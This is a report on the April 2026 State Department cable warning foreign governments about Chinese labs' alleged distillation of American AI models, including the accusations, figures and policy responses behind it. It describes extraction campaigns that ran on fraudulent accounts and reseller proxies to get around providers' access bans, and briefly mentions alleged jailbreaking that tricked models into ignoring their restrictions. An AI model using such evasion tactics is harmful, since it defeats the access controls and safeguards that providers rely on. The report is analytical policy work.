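# The April 2026 US State Department cable on distilled Chinese AI models and how governments responded

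## Distillation, open-weight models and diplomatic cables

On 24 April 2026 the US State Department sent a cable to its embassies and consulates around the world, telling diplomats to raise the "extraction and distillation" of American AI models with foreign officials. Satter (2026) reported for Reuters that the department had ordered a global push to draw attention to what Washington says is widespread theft by Chinese companies from American AI laboratories. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to the longer Reuters text in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026).

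DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose low-cost model drew worldwide attention in 2025, released a preview of a new model, V4, on the day of the cable. Moonshot AI develops the Kimi models. MiniMax says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants stronger action against the practice. In February 2026 all three companies had models in the top 15 of a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

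### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends a large set of prompts to the teacher, stores the answers, and removes duplicates, errors and answers that fail a check. The developer then trains the student on the remaining prompts and answers, adjusting its internal numbers until it is likely to produce the teacher's answer to each prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop, since the finished student can generate the data for the next round.

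Distillation began as a way to make large models cheaper to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean worked on image and speech recognition at Google. Their central observation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) was that the relative probabilities a trained classifier assigns to wrong answers carry information about how it generalises. For example, a classifier may assign a very low probability to a picture of a BMW being a garbage truck, but a many times lower one to its being a carrot. A student model that learns these ratios gets far more from each example than it would from the correct label alone.

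To convert a model's raw scores into probabilities, Hinton and his co-authors used the standard softmax formula with an adjustable temperature *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the teacher's score for option *i*. At *T* = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, so that differences among the unlikely options grow large enough to affect training. The student computes its own probabilities $q_i$ at the same temperature, and training reduces the cross-entropy between the two sets:

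$$L = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

The loss *L* is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the developer adds up the loss over every token position in the answer. Where the correct answers were known, Hinton and colleagues also trained the student to predict them, but gave this objective less weight. They multiplied the teacher-matching part by $T^2$ because its influence on training otherwise shrinks as the temperature rises.

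The researchers' test on handwritten digits shows how much a small network can learn from a large one's probabilities. The large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained without those probabilities made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every example of the digit 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected a single bias setting, it still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

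### What an outsider can copy

All of this assumes access to the teacher's probabilities, but a customer of a commercial model normally reaches it through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) and gets back text. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, describes this as the practical reality for anyone distilling from proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude. Researchers call distillation from text alone "black-box" and distillation that uses the probabilities "white-box".

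In an invented example, a teacher model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and answers "Canberra". It gives Canberra a probability of 0.81, Sydney 0.16 and Melbourne 0.03. (Raising the temperature to 2 would flatten these to about 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12.) Two student models both give Canberra 0.70, but one gives Sydney 0.25 and Melbourne 0.05, while the other reverses those two figures. Measured against the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 1, the loss is 0.60 for the student that ranks Sydney higher and 0.81 for the one that ranks Melbourne higher, so training can correct the mistaken ranking. An outsider sees only the word "Canberra" and has to treat its probability as 1 and all others as 0. The loss is then −ln 0.70, or about 0.36, for both students, so training on that answer can't correct the ranking of Sydney and Melbourne.

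As van Duijn and colleagues show, black-box distillation is mathematically the same as ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. The difference is that a stronger model wrote the answers. The method predates chatbots. Kim and Rush's *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) applied it to machine translation by training a smaller network on a teacher model's translations of the training set.

How much a student model gains from a teacher's text alone varies. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained smaller open models on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Plain imitation raised the score of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from 45.8 to 47.5, compared with 51.7 for the teacher. A second method added a network that learned to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded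 the student for answers that this network scored highly. This brought the small model to 48.9 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 52.1, level with the teacher. However, the larger model was already close to the teacher at 50.0, and the test measured the quality of chat answers, which are much easier to imitate than long technical work. On one set of questions unlike the training prompts, plain imitation made the 14-billion-parameter model slightly worse.

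A stronger teacher does not always help. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "learnability gap", in which small students sometimes learn more from the short reasoning of a modest teacher than from the long reasoning of a leading one. Training also differs from use. The student is trained on the teacher's sentences but must later continue its own, including any mistakes, and these errors compound over a long task.

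CNAS lists four ways companies can use a teacher model: generating new training material, drawing out the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer, cleaning existing data, and grading. In grading, the student model attempts a problem, and the teacher's mark serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. This lets the student learn from the teacher without copying its text.

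None of these methods gives a developer the teacher model itself. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, told senators two days before the cable that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building a model, but not steal one wholesale. Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, thought there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. But she thought it unlikely that distillation was the only or even the main reason they kept pace.

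### Ordinary practice and disputed cases

AI laboratories routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and OpenAI offers paying customers tools to distil its models into their own versions. Academics distil commercial models for research, and according to Toner most people in the field regard this as legitimate as long as the researchers are not building a commercial rival. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed of the public accusations against the three Chinese firms, describes the technique as widely used and legitimate.

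The dispute is over permission. Anthropic complains that the three firms broke its terms of service, evaded its ban on commercial access from China, and used thousands of fake accounts, many of them run by resellers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. CNAS considers access unauthorised if it evades a provider's technical, contractual, identity or geographic controls. The US government uses "adversarial distillation" to mean distillation done covertly and against the wishes of the teacher model's owner. eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* notes that "extraction", the other word in the cable, often refers to reproducing a system's abilities through repeated queries without the owner's cooperation. Many writers, however, use "extraction" and "distillation" interchangeably.

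It is hard to tell from a single request whether the use is permitted, because a prompt for a careful data analysis looks the same whether it comes from an accountant or from a laboratory gathering training data. Anthropic instead looks for a pattern of tens of thousands of near-identical prompts from coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. Because the company holds the records, outsiders mostly have to take its word for what they contain. Toner describes the conduct as a breach of contract, but whether it is also legally theft is disputed.

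### Open weights

A trained model consists of numbers called weights or parameters, which for the leading systems take up perhaps several terabytes. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on servers they control and sell access to the models. They can raise the price, refuse customers in a particular country or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with enough computing power can download them, run the model and train it further.

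DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax all release open-weight models, which limits what any government can do about them after release. If a ministry in a third country installs a Kimi model on its own machines, the model runs without any connection to Moonshot or the United States. No one could disable that copy remotely, even if Washington later concluded that Moonshot had trained the model on stolen answers. The ministry might lose access to later versions and fixes, but its existing copy would keep working. Anthropic has similarly warned that the abilities of an openly released model spread beyond any single government's control.

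Washington has more power over access at home. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported in July that the administration had earlier considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations subject to special licensing rules. This would in effect cut off American access to their models without a licence, the article said, and it would affect American companies at once. CNAS observes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer open-weight models from the same three Chinese firms through their cloud services. A foreign customer who rents a Chinese model from an American cloud is therefore also exposed to American rules in a way that one running its own copy on its own servers is not. For everyone else, the United States has to rely on diplomats to persuade or apply pressure.

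Open weights also make further distillation easier. Anyone who downloads them can see the model's full output probabilities and train a student model on them, without a provider who could monitor the activity or close the account. If a Chinese laboratory did distill abilities from an American model and then published the resulting weights, other developers could distill those abilities into their own models without using the American company's service.

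### Cables and demarches

A cable is an official message between the State Department and its posts abroad. The name dates from the telegraph era. Slate reported that people inside the department saw little practical difference between a cable and an e-mail, but that veterans objected to dropping the category. According to the U.S. State Department's *How to Use Telegrams* (2007), a chapter of its correspondence handbook, an officer drafts the text and obtains clearance from the other offices and agencies concerned, and an authorised official approves it. If the cable is classified, the drafter marks each paragraph with its classification level. The senior watch officer in the department's operations centre clears messages meant for every embassy and consulate before they go to a collective address, "all diplomatic and consular posts".

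A cable may only inform embassies, or it may order a demarche, a formal presentation of one government's position or request to another. Under the U.S. State Department's *Using Diplomatic Notes* (2007), only the State Department may instruct a post to make one, even when the substance comes from a different agency. The instructions should state the objective, the arguments, likely counter-arguments with suggested rebuttals, and any pitfalls or sensitivities of other American agencies. They should also include talking points, which the embassy can usually adapt. The ambassador or any official under the ambassador's authority may deliver the message, and the embassy decides whom to see unless Washington specifies a rank. The recipient is usually the relevant office of the foreign ministry, but in extreme cases it is the foreign minister or head of state, according to *Demarching Orders* (2013)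 by ADST, an association that collects diplomats' recollections. The visitor normally leaves a written version behind. In April 2026 the department sent Beijing a separate demarche request alongside the worldwide cable.

The host government may well answer during the meeting. Under the handbook, the embassy is to report the official's name, title and response by cable, so the first written record of a foreign reply is often an internal American document. AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, compares diplomats' need for confidentiality with that of doctors and lawyers, and notes that the State Department waits at least 30 years before publishing diplomatic correspondence in its historical series. American secrecy rules also presume that leaking foreign government information damages national security.

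A host government could publish its side of the exchange, but it seldom has much reason to. In this case, a public answer would have meant taking a position on an accusation against Chinese companies in front of both Washington and Beijing, when a private remark to an embassy official would do. The lack of a public reply is therefore poor evidence that diplomats failed to deliver the message or that the ministry ignored it.

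## The accusations that led to the cable, January 2025 to April 2026

### Suspicions about DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and its results came close to those of OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price. Within days, people in Washington were asking whether DeepSeek had done this alone. Bloomberg reported that in late 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said on television that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, but gave no details. OpenAI began privately raising the matter soon after R1 appeared, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

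Some of the public evidence was weak. Users had noticed that V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. This could happen if DeepSeek had trained V3 on answers it got directly from ChatGPT, but also if it had only collected web pages where other people had posted ChatGPT's answers.

In September 2025, in material accompanying their R1 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the base version of V3 had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. They said some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI models, so V3 might have picked up knowledge from these models indirectly, but that they had not added such text on purpose. They also told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out copying, but thought other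 laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested that DeepSeek's method would probably work without it. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from customers, which would have made it hard to copy. Outsiders cannot verify DeepSeek's statement because the company has not published the training data, and the statement does not cover Claude or any later DeepSeek model.

### OpenAI's memo to Congress

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, reported that the company published it the same day. In written testimony to the same committee in April, Mahmood gave the memo's title as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI".

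OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American laboratories. It said it had seen people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees develop ways around its access restrictions, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. They reached the models through third-party routers, which pass requests along and can conceal who sent them. OpenAI also said they had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

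If OpenAI identified the accounts correctly, this is evidence that DeepSeek staff wanted the outputs and made an effort to get them. It does not show how much of the output DeepSeek used to train a finished model, or whether that improved the model.

OpenAI could close the accounts it found, but it had no obvious way to punish a company in China that opened new ones through an intermediary. FDD gave Congress a reason to treat this as more than a breach of contract by arguing that Chinese laboratories were using distillation to get around American export controls on advanced chips. A laboratory with too few chips to develop an ability from scratch might acquire some of it by training on the answers of a competitor's model.

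### Anthropic's evidence

Eleven days later, Anthropic reported that it had counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. An exchange is presumably one request and Claude's reply, though the company does not define the word.

The three firms wanted different things from Claude. MiniMax's requests concerned agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software over many steps, and coordinating software tools. Moonshot's were more varied, including data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer, and it later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and to grade answers against a marking scheme. It also asked for versions of politically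 sensitive questions that would be safe under Chinese censorship. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

Anthropic attributed each campaign with "high confidence", using IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), the technical data attached to requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. Details in the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff.

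The MiniMax case may be the strongest, because Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running and could compare its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. It is harder to explain why a large group of supposedly separate customers would switch together than why one ordinary customer would switch to a better model.

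Anthropic gave no dates for the campaigns, no list of accounts, and only one sample prompt, which it described as an approximation. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the attribution or estimate how often the method identifies the wrong company. They also can't check how Anthropic separated the laboratories' requests from everyone else's. Anthropic says that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic's count of the laboratories' requests would be too high if it included some of those customers' requests, or too low if Anthropic missed some accounts.

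### What the figures amount to

The three minimum figures add up to 16.55 million exchanges, or about 690 per account. An ordinary customer could reach that number within days, since a programmer's coding agent may send a new request each time it opens a file or runs a test. Use also varied widely between accounts. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and even 999 accounts would have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the overall average.

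The table below compares these exchanges with the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reported using in V3's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The comparison uses an assumed average of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, for each of Claude's answers.

| Company | Exchanges, at least | Share of total | Tokens at 2,000 per exchange | Relative to V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
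| MiniMax | 13 million | 78.5% | 26 billion | 0.18% |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 20.5% | 6.8 billion | 0.05% |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.9% | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| All three | 16.55 million | 100% | 33.1 billion | 0.22% |

Even if the average answer were five times longer, the total would be only about 1.1 percent of V3's pretraining data. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made about 1 percent of the exchanges, and MiniMax made about 87 times as many as DeepSeek.

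The DeepSeek campaign was small enough that it may have been one team's experiment. Anthropic traced the accounts to specific researchers, which is equally consistent with a company-wide project. Laboratories also test competitors' models to compare them with their own, which can take many thousands of requests. For DeepSeek, the kind of request is therefore better evidence than the volume. A laboratory has little need to ask a competitor's model for the reasoning behind a finished answer unless it wants that reasoning as training material.

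### Why a small amount can matter

The comparison with pretraining is also somewhat misleading, because a developer would mostly use Claude's answers after pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token by training on trillions of tokens. The developer then fine-tunes it on far fewer worked examples and applies reinforcement learning. These later stages largely determine how well the model reasons, writes code and uses tools, the abilities Anthropic says all three firms sought.

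DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, according to its paper. It then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same examples, without reinforcement learning, and they became much better at mathematics. The 150,000 exchanges are nearly a fifth as many as those examples, which does not look negligible.

A carefully chosen training set can be far smaller. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The Qwen model's score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15. Its pretraining data probably covered most of the necessary mathematics, and the examples trained it to reason at length using that knowledge. A laboratory starting without a strong model would have gained much less from the same 1,000 examples.

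Distillers can get more training data from the same amount of output by having Claude grade attempts and write tasks. A grade from Claude may be only a few tokens long but apply to a long attempt by the student model. Anthropic says distillers also use its models to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. If Claude wrote 50,000 tasks and a student model tried each one 16 times, the student would have 800,000 attempts to learn from, almost none of them in Claude's words.

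However, a single finished example may take many exchanges, since a coding task can require dozens of requests. If the average were 30, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to about 430,000 tasks, and MiniMax would have had to discard those that failed. This would still be a substantial collection for the later stages of training. The figures therefore make it plausible that MiniMax and Moonshot gained something useful, but don't show how much.

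Anthropic went further, saying that the apparently rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depended "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. It has long supported chip export controls, and it used the figures to defend them. It argued that outsiders were mistaken to take that progress as proof that the controls had failed, and that extraction at scale itself required advanced chips. Establishing how much a model depended on Claude would require comparing versions trained with and without Claude's answers, or at least knowing what else went into the training. Anthropic published no such comparison and no account of the other training data. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation the next day and raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

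### Sharing between competitors

A distiller that loses its accounts at one laboratory can move to another, so it helps if laboratories tell each other which accounts and payment methods to look for. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were cautiously sharing some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they all belong to. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the companies were unsure how much antitrust law allowed them to share. The article, by a member of the Law Reform Institute who favours sanctions on the Chinese laboratories, argues that narrow sharing would probably be lawful, but that company lawyers would hold it back without official guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission assured companies that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing of information about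 cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute asked the two agencies for similar guidance on distillation.

An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai presents the companies' cooperation and the government measures that followed as one campaign. According to the analysis, US unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models, turned a technical dispute into a new round of technology controls. Congress and the White House did act within weeks of the companies' disclosures, which gives this account some support, but the accusations could be true even if the motives for making them were commercial or strategic.

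### The House bill

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April 2026. His co-sponsor was John Moolenaar, chairman of the select committee that had received OpenAI's memo. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on 22 April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from IAPS, a think tank that wants the government to do more.

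The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines the offence, a "model extraction attack", as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also get around the owner's access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that forbid training on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, their concentration on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and how well the activity matches another model's development schedule. Anthropic had relied on much the same signs in February.

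Breaking the terms of service would thus be enough, even for a customer who gave a real name and paid full price. The bill also applies beyond China and Russia, because it defines an "entity of concern" to include any foreign person who conducts such an attack on an American-owned model. A French or Indian company that trained a competing model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, could fall under it.

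If the bill became law, the government would have 180 days to assess who had carried out attacks and who had sold the attackers access. It would publish a list of attackers and draw up a diplomatic strategy for working with allies. A panel of officials would vote on adding those responsible to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets. Huizenga originally assigned the assessment to the State Department. He moved it to the Commerce Department at the committee meeting, two days before the State Department began its own diplomatic campaign.

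The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated in May that the work would need the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million through 2031. The office expected the bill to affect "very few" additional people and companies.

In June Huizenga proposed attaching the bill to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would limit the Entity List vote to attacks that took place after the government finished its first assessment. The conduct that OpenAI and Anthropic described in February would not trigger a vote, although the president could still freeze assets over earlier attacks.

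The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. In October members of both parties proposed a separate bill under which NIST, the US standards agency, would write guidance on countering distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). The Commerce Department could have added the Chinese laboratories to the Entity List without a new law, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that as of October it had not done so over distillation. In November a joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the select committee still recommended that the government penalize illicit extraction.

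### The White House memorandum

On 23 April, the day after the committee vote, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), sent the heads of federal agencies a memo titled "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models" (NSTM-4). Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major US response to the companies' complaints.

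Kratsios wrote that the government had information that foreign entities, mainly based in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil leading American systems. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios alleged in the memo that the campaigns exposed proprietary information by using proxy accounts to avoid detection and by jailbreaking models, or tricking them into ignoring their restrictions.

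He said that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). But he was concerned that they could appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and so undercut American companies. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he also alleged that distillation let foreign developers remove security protocols and mechanisms meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

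The memo committed the administration to four things:

- to tell American AI companies about attempts at large-scale distillation, including the tactics and the actors involved
- to help the companies coordinate with one another
- to develop best practices with industry for detecting and countering the campaigns
- to "explore a range of measures" for holding foreign actors accountable

It also acknowledged that distillation has legitimate uses, including in the development of open-weight models.

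The Next Web (2026) pointed out that this was a policy statement, without the force of an executive order or a regulation. It came with no sanctions or additions to the Entity List. IAPS complained that Kratsios had named no legal authority for punishing anyone and had ignored the laboratories' access to American chips, including chips they could rent in other countries. Specific penalties may have been awkward then because President Trump was due in Beijing on 13 May.

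The memo gave the companies' complaint official backing, because Kratsios cited information held by the government. But it did not establish how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress came from distillation. Just Security's article, written after the memo and in favour of a tougher response, conceded that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted companies. It also said that some of the networks that provide access to American models operate outside China, so the United States would need other governments' help to disrupt them. The State Department sent its cable the day after the memo.

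## What the cable said and what it asked diplomats to do

### The only first-hand account

Everything known about the cable's wording comes from Reuters. *Exclusive-US State Dept orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek* (Satter, 2026) quoted five passages, about 110 words in total, from a copy Reuters had seen. Reuters did not publish the document, and no fuller text, second leak or official confirmation has appeared since. Later accounts rely on the same story. Just Security wrote only that the department had "reportedly" instructed its diplomats, and Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) credited Reuters for its description.

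The story changed a little over the day. In an early version, Satter called the document a "follow-up cable" to the White House memo and saw it as a sign that the administration was taking the companies' concerns seriously. The final version dropped both remarks and added a denial from the Chinese embassy. The early version also said the memo and cable "promise to raise tensions" with Beijing, while the final version said they "could well" do so. Both versions contain the same quotations from the cable.

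The State Department did not respond to Reuters before publication. In February, Reuters had obtained an earlier cable in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to oppose foreign limits on moving data across borders. Satter and Alper reported that the department would not comment on that cable but restated its policy, partly in the cable's words. The best support for the April cable is the OSTP memo, which matches more than half of the quoted words almost exactly. The match shows that the text was in line with administration policy, but it can't confirm the parts that have no counterpart in the memo, such as the company names.

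### The instruction and its purposes

The department told diplomats to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation" of American models with foreign officials. Satter did not report which ministries or what rank of official they should approach. "Adversaries" is harsher than the memo's "foreign entities". American officials generally use it for rival states, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had accused companies. The quoted passages contain no allegation that the Chinese government ordered the distillation.

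One of the cable's two stated purposes was to warn people about "the risks of utilizing AI models distilled from" proprietary American ones. This warning concerned harm to customers, such as a ministry or bank in a third country that runs a DeepSeek or Kimi model, whereas the February accusations concerned harm to the American companies whose models had been copied. The quoted passages say that a distilled model may perform worse than its test results suggest and may lack safeguards. They don't mention legal risks, such as a user's possible liability for running a model trained on stolen answers.

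The other purpose was to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach by the U.S. government". The department presented the conversations as preparation but did not commit itself to a next step, such as returning with evidence or asking for help.

The cable added that "a separate demarche request and message" had gone to Beijing "for raising with China". The recipient was presumably the American embassy, which would then approach Chinese officials. Satter did not report what the message contained or whether the embassy delivered it.

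The word "separate" is ambiguous. The department may have wanted every post to deliver a demarche, with a different version for Beijing, or it may have wanted one only in Beijing. The distinction matters little in practice, because a demarche need not demand anything. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (2005) says that demarches generally aim to persuade, inform or gather information, although a government may also use one to protest. A protest would have made sense in Beijing, but elsewhere the department had no complaint against the host government.

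### What came from the White House memo

The two longest quotations are near copies of sentences that Michael Kratsios had sent to federal agencies the day before. The table compares the two documents, using only the parts of the cable that Reuters reported.

| Subject | OSTP memo, 23 April | Cable, 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| Intended audience | Heads of US agencies | Foreign officials, through US diplomats |
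| Accused parties | Foreign entities, mainly in China; no companies named | "Adversaries"; DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax mentioned |
| Performance of distilled models | Below the original, but seemingly comparable on some tests at much lower cost | The same claim, in the reverse order |
| Safeguards | Distillation allows foreign actors to remove them | Campaigns "deliberately strip" them |
| Legitimate distillation | Acknowledged | Not reported |
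| Next steps | Help for American companies; possible penalties | Possible follow-up with other governments |

The cable reversed the order of the memo's performance claim, which changed the emphasis. In the memo, as Asia Times quoted it, Kratsios conceded that distilled models fell short of the original, then warned of their low price and good results on selected tests. The cable's version of the claim began with the low price and ended with the shortcomings. An American official worried about competition would care most about the low price, while a foreign official choosing a model would want to know what shortcomings came with it. The change may have been routine editing, but it suits a message to potential customers.

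The cable and Kratsios's memo may differ more substantially in their claims about safeguards. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, Kratsios wrote that the campaigns "allow those actors to deliberately strip security protocols" and undo mechanisms meant to keep models neutral. Satter's quotation from the cable includes both points but starts at "deliberately strip", after where "allow" would have appeared. Either the State Department turned a possibility into a statement of fact, or Reuters shortened the sentence. If MiniMax had distilled Claude and then trained its own model to refuse dangerous requests, the memo's claim could still be true, but the claim that the campaigns do strip safeguards would be false for that model.

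Kratsios had also called distillation a "vital part" of a competitive AI industry, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He objected to its use to undermine American research, and wrote that there was "nothing open about supposedly open models" built through malicious exploitation. Neither point appears in the quoted parts of the cable. If the department left out distillation's value to the industry, diplomats would have been poorly prepared for officials who replied that American laboratories distil models too. But the quoted parts total only 110 words, probably a small share of the document, and the point may have been elsewhere in it.

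### The company names

The cable's most important addition was to name companies. Kratsios's memo had not identified any, as Defense One noted, and OpenAI's memo to Congress had accused only DeepSeek. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three companies that Anthropic accused in February. It is unclear from Satter's report whether the department relied on Anthropic's account, its own intelligence or both. It is also unclear whether the department accused each company separately, since Satter wrote only that the cable "also mentioned" Moonshot and MiniMax. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) publicly accused all three in detail and also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI.

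Naming companies made the warning easier to act on than if it had mentioned only "foreign entities". An official who heard "Moonshot AI" could ask whether any department was using Kimi. However, each company has released several models, and Anthropic had given no dates for the campaigns. A ministry running an older DeepSeek model therefore couldn't tell from the company's name whether that version was alleged to contain anything taken from an American model.

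### What Washington asked of host governments

As far as Reuters reported, the department asked other governments only to listen. The quoted text contains no request to ban the models, change procurement rules or join sanctions.

Many Western governments and some Asian ones had already barred their officials from using DeepSeek over data privacy concerns. These apply mainly to DeepSeek's app and online service, which send the user's text to the company, and are much weaker for an open-weight model running on a government's own servers. The cable's warnings were about the model itself, so they also applied to self-hosted copies. A government that already wanted broader restrictions could have cited these warnings in support.

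Washington would have found it awkward to demand restrictions, because it had not yet penalised any of the three companies for distillation. IAPS complained that even the House bill, which a committee had approved two days earlier, did not explicitly bar federal agencies from using the accused companies' models. IAPS proposed an amendment to bar such use, with exemptions for research and national security.

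Other governments could probably have helped more with the resellers. A House report published a week before the memo found that Chinese users kept their access to American models through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad, according to ASIS International. It also found vendors openly selling such access on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where the top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions. An embassy could ask its host government to investigate a reseller based there. Such a request would be an obvious use for the "follow-up" that the cable mentioned, but Reuters didn't report one.

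The February cable on data rules was more specific. Its heading called it an "action request", according to CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). It told diplomats to track proposals to restrict the movement of data, and supplied talking points promoting an international privacy forum the United States had helped found. A July cable supplied talking points against the idea that Washington had a "kill switch" for American technology, according to Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026). Satter reported on both the February and April cables but described nothing similar in April's. This is weak evidence that the April cable asked less of diplomats, since a short news story can easily omit such details.

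Several things about the April cable therefore remain unknown:

- whether the department attached any evidence beyond the companies' public statements
- whether it supplied talking points or answers to likely objections
- whether diplomats had a deadline for holding the conversations or reporting the replies
- whether allies, neutral countries and China's close partners were to hear the same message
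- who approved the cable and whether any of it was classified

The most important question is probably what evidence diplomats could offer. An official who had read Anthropic's February report would have learned little from a diplomat who could only repeat it. The memo said the government had its own information, but a cable to every post would have been an unlikely place to disclose sensitive intelligence. The department might have shared more with close allies by other means.

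### DeepSeek V4

On the day of the cable, DeepSeek previewed V4. The largest version, V4-Pro, had 1.6 trillion parameters, which according to Fudan University made it the world's largest open-weight model. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens, well below the price of comparable American models. Asia Times reported DeepSeek's claim that V4-Pro did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests when given plenty of time to reason. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 the day before the preview.

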